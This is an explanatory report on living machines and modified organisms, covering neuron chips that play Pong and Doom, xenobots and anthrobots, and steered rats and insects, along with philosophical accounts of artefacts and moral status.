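# Living Machines and Altered Organisms: Where the Line Falls and Whether It Matters Morally

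## The question and the terms it needs

Engineers can now build devices partly out of living cells, and biologists can alter living animals so that a person can steer them much like a device. The Australian company Cortical Labs sells a computer in which human nerve cells grow across a silicon chip. The chip sends electrical pulses to the cells and reads the pulses they send back. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* describes a demonstration in which about 200,000 of these cells clumsily controlled a video game's main character. Other laboratories insert fine silver wires into the antennae of a live cockroach. A current in the left antenna makes the insect turn right, and a current in the right antenna makes it turn left. *Paraborg*, a 2026 paper on cockroaches that deliver emergency drugs, reports that stronger stimulation produces a more intense turn.

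Most people would probably call the chip a machine and the cockroach an animal. This is a guess from ordinary English usage, since *Ethics and responsibility in biohybrid robotics research* (2024) describes the public perception of such work as "still unexplored". Cortical Labs, which makes the chip, advertises it as a "code deployable biological computer". Brett Kagan, its chief scientific officer, told Scientific American that the chip is "a system", not an animal or anything even as complex as an insect.

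Yet both objects join living neurons to electrodes, and in each case a person set up the arrangement for their own purpose. The chip even carries human cells, which the cockroach does not. Several differences might still explain the verdict. The cockroach hatched from an egg, had a life before the wires went in, and can feed itself. The neurons on the chip were never part of a brain, and a life-support unit keeps them alive for up to six months. Someone made the chip for a job, whereas nobody made the cockroach. It is not obvious which of these differences is decisive, or what to say about an object that resembles the chip in some of these ways and the cockroach in others.

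This report asks what separates a machine built from living tissue from an organism that someone has modified, and whether that difference affects moral status, meaning whether the thing counts for its own sake when people decide how to treat it. An answer to one question does not settle the other. Gardeners distinguish trees from shrubs without thinking that a tree has a claim on us that a shrub lacks. A distinction can also be important when its boundary is blurred, as with childhood and adulthood. Some ethicists doubt that classification is the right place to start. Monash Lens' *Pigs with human brain cells and biological chips*, which considers part-human pigs alongside neurons on chips, argues against deciding how to treat such things by fitting them into existing categories, and recommends asking about their moral status directly.

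### Cells, organisms and machines

A cell is the smallest unit of living matter that can take in nutrients and repair itself. A bacterium is a single cell, while a cockroach has a great many. A stem cell has not yet specialised. It can keep dividing, and its descendants can become muscle, skin or nerve cells. Biologists can also turn adult tissue back into stem cells, which is how the neurons on the chip are made. Technicians isolate certain cells from a little of a donor's blood or skin, convert them into stem cells and then grow what Kagan calls an indefinite supply of neural cells. Most earlier work used neurons from living animals. Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023) point out in *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that every increase in the scale of that method would mean killing more animals.

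A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Its signal, called an action potential or spike, is a rapid change in the voltage across its outer membrane that lasts roughly a millisecond. Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that neurons use so little energy partly because they are silent most of the time. Because the signal is electrical, an electrode can detect or trigger it, in a dish or in a living body. Neurons in a dish may lie in a flat layer or form a neural organoid, a small three-dimensional cluster of neural tissue that grows from stem cells and models part of a brain but is not itself a brain. Kagan and colleagues warn that these two labels hide a continuum, since cultures differ enormously in size, cell variety and complexity. Living tissue of either sort is called a biological computing substrate when people use it to process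 information.

"Organism" is harder to define. In everyday use it means an individual living thing, such as a bacterium, an oak or a cockroach. A skin cell in a dish is alive, but few people would call it an organism. The everyday sense doesn't settle whether the word applies to xenobots, which are moving clusters of cells from the frog genus *Xenopus*, less than a millimetre long, that researchers shape or assemble in the laboratory. Four of the scientists behind xenobots give their separate views in *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2023). Douglas Blackiston, the biologist who built them, writes there that his discipline has no operational definition of "organism", one that would tell an experimenter what to check for, and that some of his colleagues think the word has no technical meaning at all. He does not count xenobots as organisms on any definition.

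A machine is an arrangement of parts that does work for a user, and the parts need not be metal. Blackiston holds that a robot is anything rationally designed, autonomous and able to do work that humans specify, whatever its material, and he cites robots made with pinecones and oat seeds. Here, a living machine is a device that someone assembled to serve a human purpose and whose working parts include living cells. A modified organism is a plant, animal or microbe that someone has altered by genetic change, surgery, grafting or implants. The neuron chip is clearly a living machine, and the wired cockroach is clearly a modified organism.

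Other definitions in the field put the boundary elsewhere. Michael Levin, another of the four xenobot researchers, defines a "biomachine" as a construct with at least some living, naturally evolved components, configured to give another agent some rational control over its form and function for a useful purpose. Apart from the word "construct", nothing in that definition seems to exclude the cockroach.

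The broadest of these terms is "artefact". The entry on artefacts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard definition as an object that someone intentionally made for a purpose, and traces the idea to Aristotle's contrast with things that exist by nature. Güngür (2023) observes in *Artifact Concept Pluralism* that philosophers share this rough idea but don't agree on how to make it exact. This report uses a slightly wider sense, in which an artefact is a thing that exists, or has the features it has, because someone intentionally made it so. An organism can therefore also be an artefact in some of its features. For example, a cockroach responds to a radio signal only because an engineer made it do so, although no engineer made its legs or gut.

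### Moral status, interests and sentience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines a thing as having moral status if it matters morally, at least to some degree, for its own sake. Moral status is also called "moral standing" or "moral considerability." DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Moral Status*, a chapter of their *A Theory of Bioethics*, explain the idea by contrasting people with objects. Harming a person for no reason wrongs that person, but wantonly destroying a beautiful painting or a working car wrongs, if anyone, only the people with a claim on it. People disagree about whether cruelty to a dog wrongs the dog or only those who care for it. A vandal who smashes the chip wrongs the laboratory that owns it, and the question of moral status is whether the vandal also wrongs anything that was living on it.

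A good reason to treat something carefully therefore doesn't prove that it has moral status. Kant argued that people should avoid cruelty to animals because the habit might lead them to mistreat other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who spares an animal for this kind of reason does so for the sake of those other people. Likewise, a rule protecting neural tissue in a dish could exist only for the donor's benefit.

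DeGrazia and Millum make the concept more exact by way of interests. On their analysis, a being X has moral status if and only if:

- X has interests;
- moral agents have obligations about how they treat X; and
- those obligations rest on X's interests.

Here, a being has an "interest" in something if it can make things better or worse for the being itself. A dog has an interest in not being kicked, but a car has no interest in being oiled, because running badly without oil isn't bad for the car itself.

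Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. A creature that could feel only pain would be sentient. Sentience requires more than responsiveness, which a thermostat has, and more than learning. Some writers use the word differently. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) applies it to cultured neurons in a simulated game, but the results it highlights are better performance over time and changes in electrical activity, neither of which is a feeling. In their 2023 paper, Kagan and colleagues complain that writers in the field use its key terms interchangeably and seldom define them, and they list "sentience" among the hardest.

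These definitions leave open which things have moral status. DeGrazia and Millum argue that all and only sentient beings do, because only sentient beings have interests, but others reject this view. Biocentrists hold that every living thing has a good of its own that counts morally, whether or not it can feel, so on their view even a plant may have moral status. People have also asked whether species, ecosystems and mountains have it. They disagree, too, about whether moral status comes in degrees, so that a rabbit might have some and a human being full moral status.

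A being has moral status, and is called a moral patient, if others owe it consideration. It is a moral agent if it can answer for its acts and so can deserve blame for them. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. In *Agents versus recipients*, Haksar (1998) calls patients "recipients" and observes that on the utilitarian view all sentient beings are owed consideration to the extent that they have feelings, which makes animals recipients although they are not agents. He doubts that a being can be an agent without being a recipient, unless "agent" is used in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations.

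With the chip and the cockroach, only patienthood is in dispute. Nobody proposes to hold the neurons responsible for firing shots in the game, and how well they play is poor evidence of what anyone owes them. Kagan and colleagues cite the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought the question to ask about animals was whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. They write that, on this view, even human-like intelligence in such a system would not in itself imply moral status, but they add that the neural architecture it needs might make richer experience possible.

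### What people call these things

"Bio-AI" is a loose popular label. Digital Journal's opinion piece *Bio AI* applies it to xenobots, brain organoids and neurons on chips, while izaktait's *Artificial Biological Intelligence* uses "bio-AI technology" to refer to the neuron chip. Researchers use narrower names, most of which imply a classification.

In their 2023 paper, Kagan and colleagues define "synthetic biological intelligence" as the result of deliberately combining biological and silicon materials *in vitro* (in laboratory glassware, outside any body) to obtain goal-directed or otherwise intelligent behaviour. They distinguish it from brain-computer interfaces because it "does not involve whole organisms". This definition separates the chip from the cockroach before anyone has examined either. Schottlender and colleagues, who found several conflicting definitions in use, add the requirement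 of a closed loop, in which the neurons' activity changes their surroundings and the neurons receive feedback about the change. "Organoid intelligence", coined in *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community*, refers to similar work with three-dimensional cultures. Schottlender and colleagues think it emphasises biological structure and development more than performing a task.

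Other terms come from robotics. A "biohybrid robot" fuses living material with mechanical structures, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Construction, Control, and Application of Cyborg Animal*, treat steered animals as a branch of biohybrid robots. By that usage the wired cockroach is a kind of robot, although the same review classifies its subjects by zoological class and discusses their welfare. "Biobot" is a broader term. *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* (2025) divides biobots into hybrid, fully cellular and noncellular types. The noncellular ones contain no living cells and only imitate biological forms or behaviour.

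Even members of a single team may disagree about terms. The xenobot researchers use "reconfigurable organism" in their publications, but Blackiston considers that term problematic. He prefers "biomachine" and avoids "xenobot", while Levin describes a xenobot as a "proto-organism". Sam Kriegman, a roboticist in the group, uses "xenobot" and "reconfigurable organism" as synonyms and also calls xenobots artefacts. The researchers made these objects together, so their disagreement can hardly come from ignorance of the facts.

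Such choices can have consequences. *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues, 2024) calls for agreed terms partly because language is "value laden" and can carry moral implications, especially when nobody is sure what kind of thing is being studied. Kagan has a stake in the matter because he works for and holds shares in Cortical Labs, which markets its computer as "animal-free testing". That phrase is accurate if the chip is not an animal, but it also encourages buyers to make the separate assumption that something that is not an animal raises none of the moral problems an animal would.

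An imaginary case helps to set the names aside. Suppose one laboratory removes and replaces parts of a living cockroach until what remains is a small walking body with some muscle, a cluster of neurons and a control chip. Suppose a second laboratory assembles an exactly matching body from cultured cells and manufactured parts. Nobody has done this, but the two-route example keeps the final object the same and varies only how it was made.

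## What has been built from cells and what has been altered

Real projects take both routes in the example, some starting with loose cells and others with a living animal. News reports often omit details needed to compare the projects, such as where the cells came from, how long the result survived and what the comparison groups did.

### Neurons that played Pong

The neuron chip in the Doom demonstration descends from a system called DishBrain. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reports connecting DishBrain to a simplified version of Pong, an arcade game in which a player slides a paddle up and down to return a bouncing ball.

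The team grew cultures from mouse and human cells. For the mouse cultures, they killed pregnant mice, removed the embryos at about fifteen days, dissected out part of the developing cortex (the outer layer of the brain) and spread about 800,000 cells on each chip. For the human cultures, they used stem cell lines that began with tissue from newborn boys' foreskins, turned these into cortical neurons and put about a million cells on each chip. The mouse cells were ready to use after about ten days, and these human cells after about eighty. Some human cultures survived on the chips for more than three months.

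Each chip carried a dense grid of electrodes, and software ran the game as a closed loop:

1. Eight electrodes delivered pulses to a "sensory" region. The location of the pulses represented the ball's height, and their rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball came nearer.
2. The software monitored spikes in two "motor" regions. Activity in one moved the paddle up, and activity in the other moved it down.
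3. After a hit, every electrode fired together at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second.
4. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then set off again in a random direction.

The researchers converted the electrical signals into a picture of the game for human viewers, as Scientific American explained in 2022, but the cells had no screen to look at.

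The feedback in the last two steps was based on the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of the paper. According to this principle, any self-organising system tends to reduce the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses. If cultured neurons do this, they should shift towards whatever activity prevents the unpredictable noise, and the experimenters would need no food or drug as a reward.

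To test for learning, Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of a session with the next fifteen. Their main measure was rally length, the average number of hits before a miss.

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Longer rallies over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons with information about the ball | 101, from 9 cultures | Yes |
| Human neurons with information about the ball | 138, from 11 cultures | Yes |
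| Neurons with no information about the ball | 42, from 20 cultures | No |
| Chips holding nutrient fluid but no cells | 80, from 6 chips | No |
| Random noise in a simulation | 38, from 3 random starting points | No |

The human cultures started out worse than the cell-free chips and the simulation but finished ahead of every control group. Kidney-derived cells, which are not electrically active, showed no learning. The simulated paddle moved more than any other but did not improve, which counts against the idea that stimulation helped merely by making the paddle move more.

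A second experiment of 486 sessions varied the feedback after a miss. Some cultures got the usual noise, others got a silent pause, and for a third group the ball kept bouncing. Only the cultures that received noise improved over time. The third group still had full information about the ball's position, so having this information was not enough for the cultures to improve.

This is reasonable evidence that something in the cultures changed with feedback, but weaker evidence about what changed or why. The 239 sessions with ball information came from only 20 cultures, so they are not independent trials. The human cultures produced more long rallies than the simulation but not significantly more than the cell-free chips. Kagan and colleagues also concede that the pattern of stimulation differed between conditions, and that regular pulses after a hit may simply have stabilised the connections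 that had just been active. If so, the neurons would have improved without anything like an aim of making their surroundings predictable. The team also found no robust learning from one day to the next, and cultures seemed to relearn the task at each session.

### The quarrel over "sentience"

The paper's title drew more criticism than its data. In the letter *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), thirty scientists defended what they described as a widespread negative reaction among researchers. They objected to the paper's central claim that a single layer of cultured neurons could display "intelligent and sentient behavior".

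Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had meant "sentience" to be "deflationary". Work on the free energy principle gives several everyday words a narrow technical sense. "Surprise", for instance, means self-information, the negative logarithm of an event's probability, so a rare event has high surprise whether or not anyone is startled. The 2022 paper likewise defines sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Kagan and colleagues denied trying to create a media stir and suggested that papers in the field should include glossaries.

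Under that definition, the claim in the title is much less startling. The Ethics Blog attributes the commotion to readers who took a common word in its usual sense, which is surely right about the public reaction. On the day of publication, the Science Media Centre quoted an expert who called the results unsurprising and described them as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

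Part of the dispute was about credit. The DishBrain researchers presented their 2022 paper as the first to establish goal-directed adaptation of this kind in a dish, and later acknowledged that its introduction had left out earlier work that the critics identified. Schottlender and colleagues credit Shahaf and Marom with demonstrating feedback-driven learning in cultured cortical networks in the early 2000s, but they also call DishBrain the first clear example of "learning-like adaptation" in a closed loop.

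None of this evidence shows whether the cells feel anything, since ordinary software can also improve with feedback. People describe the noise as punishment and the regular pulses as reward. Those words fit the signals' effect on later activity, but that effect doesn't show that the noise was unpleasant. Kagan told Scientific American that asking whether the cells like a game resembles asking whether a computer likes the reward function in its training program, though this comparison doesn't prove that the cells feel nothing.

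The cultures also lacked much of what a brain has, including three-dimensional structure and a sense of the body's position. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025), a review with two authors from Cortical Labs, acknowledges that engineered networks do not fully reproduce the brain's layered and modular organisation.

### The CL1 and Doom

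Cortical Labs turned this line of work into a product called the CL1. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) reports that the first batch of CL1s, in 2025, was 115 units. Each unit can house about 800,000 neurons, although the Doom demonstration used about a quarter of that number. Customers without a wet laboratory can rent access over the internet. Schottlender and colleagues list two such services, the Cortical Cloud and FinalSpark's Neuroplatform, and say that remote access has spurred the field's progress. They add that the field is still in its infancy, with no settled way to encode signals or compare results.

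Sean Cole, an independent researcher, wrote the software that connected the CL1 to Doom. In *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, Buntz (2026) examined the code and found an extensive conventional system around the cells. An encoder program converts the screen image and distances measured within the game into patterns of stimulation. The CL1 applies these to the neurons and sends back counts of their spikes, which a decoder program turns into moves and shots. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which adjusts a system's behaviour to earn more reward, runs on a separate, ordinary computer. Cole noted in the code that the CL1 "performs NO computation", apparently referring to its ordinary electronics and not the neurons.

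Buntz drew attention to Cole's warning that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it may learn to choose actions in the game by itself and ignore the cells. In the version of Cole's notes on Mintlify, a documentation site, the warning applies only to an optional, more complex decoder, and Cole adds that the random spikes he used in testing may have caused the effect.

Cole, in *doom-neuron*, his public page for the project, maintains that the cells do the learning. The decoder in the video was linear and had no bias term. In other words, it scored each action *a* with a weighted sum

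score(*a*) = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ,

where *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the spike counts on the different channels and the weights *w* depend on the action. If the cells fall silent, every count is zero and so is every score, which leaves the decoder no grounds for preferring one action. Cole reports that learning vanished when he replaced the real spikes with zeros or random numbers. Scientific American adds, without giving figures, that the combined system did better than the algorithm alone.

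These checks make it unlikely that the decoder ignored the culture, but the encoder can learn too. If the neurons respond to each pattern of stimulation in a fixed way, the encoder could learn which patterns produce useful spikes, and the culture would simply relay signals. Replacing its spikes with noise would then ruin performance even though no neuron had learned anything. A better test would compare normal cultures with cultures whose connections could not change.

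For *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, Buntz (2026) ran Cole's software with no living cells. On the main computer, 27 per cent of episodes with an intact signal passed a set score, compared with 7 per cent when noise replaced the signal and 8 per cent when the signal was removed. Buntz concluded that the decoder was not acting alone, but added that the runs could not show that living neurons learn. Since a system without neurons outperformed its own ablated versions, the same kind of advantage in a system with neurons cannot prove that the neurons did the learning.

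Cortical Labs also claims to have "solved the interface problem", according to Tom's Hardware's *‘200,000 living human neurons’ on a microchip demonstrated playing Doom*. This claim is better supported, since signals did pass between the game and living cells in real time.

Reservoir computing is a different design that doesn't use a closed loop. An engineer feeds signals into a complicated network and trains only a simple program that reads the network's responses. In 2023 Feng Guo's group at Indiana University used a human brain organoid as the network and named the system Brainoware. They converted recordings of eight people pronouncing Japanese vowels into electrical pulses, delivered these to the organoid, and trained a conventional program to identify the speaker from the organoid's activity. The program's accuracy rose from about 51 to 78 per cent over two days. The improvement disappeared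 when the researchers gave the organoid a drug that blocks changes in its connections. The Doom work needs this kind of control.

### Small bodies from frog and human cells

Unlike the neurons on a chip, xenobots can move, though the first ones, made in 2020, had no neurons. Their makers used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the shape. It generated random virtual bodies from two kinds of block, one passive and one that contracted, and simulated how each would move. It then kept the better ones, altered them slightly and repeated the process many times. Kriegman explains in Blackiston and colleagues that the aim was to find a shape likely to produce some interesting, nonrandom behaviour, such as moving forward.

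Blackiston then built the winning shapes by hand under a microscope, using skin cells from frog embryos for the passive blocks and heart muscle cells for the contracting ones. *Extracellular Vesicles-Based Drug Delivery Systems*, a review that considers xenobots as possible drug carriers, notes that they could repair themselves after damage. Many shapes that moved well in simulation failed to do so in the dish.

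A second kind followed in 2021 and needed no sculpting. The researchers cut a piece of tissue that would have become skin from an early frog embryo and left it alone. It rounded into a ball and grew cilia, tiny beating hairs that move mucus across a tadpole's skin but propel the isolated ball through water. The researchers had not altered the cells' genes, and *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality* describes the new form as arising without transgenes or added chemical signals.

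Later in 2021 the same group reported that xenobots could replicate. They put swimming xenobots in a dish with thousands of loose frog stem cells. The swimmers pushed the loose cells into heaps, and the larger heaps developed cilia and began to swim. This was replication only in a restricted sense, because the parents didn't divide or pass on any of their own cells, and the process ran down after a few rounds even though people kept supplying new cells. A C-shaped parent, again designed by an algorithm, kept the process going for longer. *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* lists the learning capacity of xenobots as unknown.

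The newest version does contain neurons. Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) call it a "neurobot" in *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*. They took a piece of embryonic frog skin, which closes into a ball in about half an hour, and inserted a clump of cells from about fifty other embryos before it closed. They had kept these cells apart from one another for three hours, which makes them turn into nerve cells. The neurobots started to swim on the third day and lived for nine or ten days, unfed, on yolk stored in their cells.

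The implanted cells became neurons. They grew fibres towards each other and the surface, carried markers of synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals), and were active in every neurobot the team recorded. No two neurobots had the same wiring. Fotowat and colleagues filmed 46 neurobots and 48 plain skin balls for half an hour each and found that the neurobots swam in more complicated paths and spent less time idle.

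It's much less clear that the neurons caused this. The team also made sham neurobots, in which the added cells did not turn into nerve tissue, and their paths were somewhat more complex too, though not significantly so. Among the neurobots, those with more nerve fibre did not swim in more complex ways. A seizure-inducing drug simplified the paths of 14 of the 16 plain balls that received it, but made the paths of most of the 16 treated neurobots more complex. This difference suggests that the neurons had some influence, but the team points out that the neurons might act indirectly, by changing which other cells grow on the surface. The neurobots also had raised activity in genes linked to visual perception, which is far short of being able to see.

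In 2023 Gizem Gumuskaya, Michael Levin and their colleagues made anthrobots from cells lining the airways of adult human donors, where cilia sweep mucus out of the lungs. In a gel, a single cell multiplied into a hollow ball with its cilia on the inside. When the researchers changed the conditions, the cilia moved to the outside and propelled the ball. Anthrobots range from about 30 to 500 micrometres across and survive for up to two months. When the team placed a cluster of them over a scratch in a sheet of cultured neurons, the neurons grew back across the gap. Nobody had designed the anthrobots to do that, and a result in a dish does not show that they would heal an injured person.

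In other devices the living cells supply only the power. In 2016 a group led by Kit Parker at Harvard made a swimming ray about 16 millimetres long from a gold skeleton, a rubbery body and about 200,000 rat heart muscle cells, modified to contract in response to light. A flash at the front started a wave of contraction that ran back along the fins, and different flash rates on the left and right steered the ray through an obstacle course. The ray had no neurons or sense organs, and the light it appeared to follow was driving its muscle directly.

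### Animals that people have altered

In 2002 Sanjiv Talwar, John Chapin and their colleagues in New York reported that they could guide live rats by radio. They implanted electrodes in five rats, in the two brain areas that receive signals from the left and right whiskers and in a bundle of fibres involved in reward. Each rat wore a small backpack with a receiver. A pulse to one whisker area cued the rat to turn, rather like a touch on that side of the face, and a pulse to the reward bundle followed when it turned correctly.

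After training in a maze, the rats climbed ladders, crossed narrow ledges and moved through rubble under an operator's direction. They also entered brightly lit open spaces, which rats usually avoid. The rats learned what the cues meant, worked for the stimulation and found their own footing. The operator never controlled their legs, so the experiment does not show that a rat can become a vehicle like a toy car.

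Engineers often steer insects by similar means. The antenna wires in the drug-carrying cockroach of 2026 act on a sense organ, and the insect's own nervous system still produces the turn. Other designs bypass the sense organs. In 2009 a Berkeley team that included Hirotaka Sato and Michel Maharbiz started and stopped the flight of large beetles by stimulating the brain near the eyes, and turned them in the air by stimulating flight muscles directly. Between pulses the beetles kept themselves level.

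Genetic change can replace the wires. In 2005, Susana Lima and Gero Miesenböck, then at Yale, bred fruit flies with an added ion channel, a protein gate in the cell's outer membrane, in chosen groups of neurons. They injected the flies with a chemical that opens the gate, in a form that stays inactive until light releases it. A laser flash then made only those neurons fire. When the chosen neurons belonged to the escape circuit, the flash triggered a behaviour the flies already had: they jumped and beat their wings.

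In 2022, Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford described rats with living human tissue in their brains. The researchers grew organoids that model human cortex and grafted them into the brains of newborn rats from a strain whose weak immune system would not reject them. Blood vessels grew into the grafts, which grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere. The human neurons became much larger than matching neurons grown in a dish. When the researchers moved a rat's whiskers, some of the human cells responded.

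The team then tested whether signals could travel in the other direction. They used human cells that fire under blue light and gave the rats water when they licked during a blue flash inside the brain. Over about two weeks, the rats learned to lick in response to blue light but not red, which showed that activity in the grafted cells could guide the animal's behavior. The rats performed no better or worse than ordinary rats on memory tests, so there was no sign that the graft had given them human abilities. The licking also does not show whether the human cells contributed anything to what the rats felt.

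### Robots with rat neurons

Some experiments connect neurons taken from an animal to a machine that serves as their body. According to Buntz, the first robots controlled by cultured rat neurons came from Steve Potter's laboratory at Georgia Tech around 1999. Buntz also reports that Thomas DeMarse, at the University of Florida, used 25,000 rat neurons to control a simulated F-22 fighter jet in 2004.

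A team at the University of Reading under Kevin Warwick and Ben Whalley later built a version on wheels. They took neurons from rat embryos, separated them and let them form new connections on an array of electrodes. When the robot's sonar detected a wall, a computer sent a pulse to the culture, and if a suitable burst of spikes came back, the computer turned the wheels. The neurons stayed in a warm incubator, apart from the robot, and exchanged signals with it by radio. The robot avoided walls only some of the time. Its successes depended on the team choosing a pathway in the culture that already responded reliably and using it for steering. Those successes alone are therefore not evidence that the neurons had learned what a wall was.

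## What a thing is made of and how it came to be

A robot controlled by rat neurons is hard to classify because it combines features of organisms and machines that used to occur separately. Deplazes and Huppenbauer (2009), in *Synthetic organisms and living machines*, start with a lion and a vacuum cleaner, which nobody would confuse, and draw four contrasts between organisms and machines.

| | Organism | Machine |
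|---|---|---|
| Composition | Cells of organic material, under the control of a genome | Metal, plastic or silicon, in arrangements that vary from one type to another |
| Origin | Gradual evolution, with no single starting moment | Design and production by people |
| Development | Grows, ages and dies through programmed changes | Keeps the form in which people built it |
| Purpose | Its own survival and reproduction | A task that serves its owner |

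They compiled the list from dictionary meanings and biological definitions, and they acknowledge that it could be longer. An object falls into a mixed category when it resembles an organism in some rows and a machine in others.

One of these is the synthetic organism, which has an organism's composition, development and purpose although people made it. Frankenstein's creature is their fictional example. A real one would be a cell that a laboratory builds from non-living chemicals and that then grows and divides unaided. Elani and Seddon (2023), in *What it means to be alive*, report a consensus that current synthetic cells are not yet living. In 2010 Craig Venter's team synthesised a genome chemically and used it to control a bacterial cell, but the rest of that cell came from an existing bacterium.

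The other mixed category is the living machine, a term that Deplazes and Huppenbauer describe as having two nearly opposite uses. In robotics and science fiction, it means a robot made of ordinary materials that pursues its own interests, such as WALL-E, the rubbish-clearing film robot that falls in love. In synthetic biology, it means a bacterium that engineers have reprogrammed to do a job. WALL-E is a machine because of what it is made of and how it came to be, while the bacterium is a machine mainly because of its purpose. Under the definitions used here, the bacterium would count as a modified organism.

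Synthetic biologists seem to choose the noun ("organism" or "machine") by a thing's purpose and the adjective by its origin. When Deplazes and Huppenbauer scored the synthetic cell and the engineered bacterium on all four contrasts, the two had equally many machine-like features, yet scientists call the synthetic cell an organism and the bacterium a machine. This is evidence of how one field uses words, and it gives some reason to suspect that composition, origin and development matter less than people assume.

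### Composition and the share of living material

By 2009, laboratories had connected cultured rat neurons to robots. This made it doubtful that machines had so far consisted of inorganic material, as Deplazes and Huppenbauer wrote that year. Composition now fails to separate even the standard examples of living machines and altered organisms. The neuron chip and the wired cockroach both combine cells with inorganic material, silicon in the chip and silver in the cockroach. The absence of electronics doesn't separate the two categories either, because neither a xenobot nor a rat with a human graft in its brain has any.

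*How to Deal with Hybrids in the Anthropocene?* classes farm animals with implanted chips, along with genetically modified food, as "hybrids" between nature and technology. The label accurately describes what they are made of, but a cow with a chip under its skin is still a cow, so mixed composition does not by itself change what kind of animal it is.

If a thing counted as an organism only when living material made up more than a certain share of its weight, any threshold that included a person with an artificial leg would also include a xenobot. A person who weighs 70 kilograms without a 4-kilogram artificial leg is about 95 per cent living material when wearing it (70/74), while a xenobot is 100 per cent. A threshold above 95 per cent would exclude the person before the xenobot. Someone who thinks that xenobots are organisms may accept that they pass this test, but whether the person is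 an organism surely doesn't depend on the weight of the leg.

A test based on how much of a thing's weight is living tissue correctly classifies the CL1 chip as a machine, but for a poor reason. A typical mammalian cell weighs a few billionths of a gram, so the 800,000 neurons that a CL1 can house weigh only a few thousandths of a gram. If engineers shrank the electronics and grew far more tissue to do the same job, the living share could pass any threshold, but the result would still be a device that someone had assembled for that job.

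The proportion of living material also depends on what counts as part of the object. In the Reading experiment, the neurons sat in an incubator while the robot moved around elsewhere. Including the incubator lowers the living share without any change to the neurons or the robot. Similarly, a surgical patient's living share would drop when they were connected to a heart-lung machine and recover afterwards.

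It might be better to measure how much of the work the living part does, but there is no common unit for adding up force, timing and support. In the Harvard ray, rat muscle supplies all the force, but it would not swim without the gold skeleton and rubber body. In a steered beetle, the electronics supply only a few well-timed pulses, and the insect does everything else. In the Doom demonstration, it isn't clear how much the cells contributed.

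Another approach is to count characteristic functions of life, such as metabolism and reproduction. Fernau, Braun and Dabrock (2020), in *What is (synthetic) life?*, interviewed twenty synthetic biologists in Germany, and one described an engineered metabolic network as, "let us say, twenty percent of life". A cockroach would score higher than a xenobot, which cannot feed itself. However, a metal robot that performed the same functions would score just as well, because this test measures what a thing does regardless of what it is made of.

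### Origin and the definition of an artefact

Deplazes and Huppenbauer's contrast between the origins of organisms and machines compares species with individual machines. They say that the origin of organisms has no date because evolution is gradual, but that is true of species, whereas a particular cockroach hatches on a particular day. A type of machine can also develop gradually, as the bicycle did. For an individual object, the relevant question is whether someone made it, which leads to the definition of an artefact.

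The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* breaks the standard definition into three conditions. Someone must have produced the object intentionally, modified its materials and done so for a purpose. Wood shavings fail the first condition because the carver does not intend to produce them. A stick that someone picks up and throws for a dog fails the second, and scraps from paper torn for no particular reason fail the third.

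Using something is not enough to make it an artefact. In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) explore a definition on which anything with a suitable place in a plan of use is an artefact, and find that it would include running water used to cool a nuclear power station. They eventually distinguish artefacts from other objects by whether people made them. By that standard, a rescue team could use an unmodified dog without turning it into an artefact.

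**Selectively bred animals.** To produce dogs with short legs, breeders choose which dogs mate over many generations. They intend the result and have a purpose, but they do nothing to the material of any particular puppy, which develops inside its mother like any other. The breed therefore fits the definition better than the individual dog does.

Parente (2018), in *Synthetic Life*, notes that the philosopher Keekok Lee calls the domesticated products of the Neolithic "biotic artifacts". Lee (2005), in *Living Organisms*, traces a change from natural to artefactual beings, which she thinks modern genetics carries further. A breeder can only choose among the variants that turn up, whereas a genetic engineer can move a gene between species that could never mate. This account explains why a mouse with a jellyfish gene seems more artificial than a dachshund. But it also makes being an artefact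 depend on how deeply people have altered an organism, so it gives no obvious point at which an animal becomes one.

**Seedless fruit.** Sperber (2007), in *Seedless Grapes*, holds that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artefactual functions at the same time. Seedless grapes may seem to be purely artefacts, since the fruit has apparently lost its reproductive function and kept only its use to people. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, the fruit still attracts animals that spread the plant. Those animals are now people, who propagate the vine from pieces of it instead of scattering seeds. Seedlessness helps the vine to multiply because growers want it.

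Sperber concludes that "artefact" has no useful definition as a theoretical term. His example of seedless grapes supports only the weaker claim that a thing can be both natural and artificial. We can still distinguish the seedlessness, which growers selected for, from the way a vine leaf captures light, which nobody selected for.

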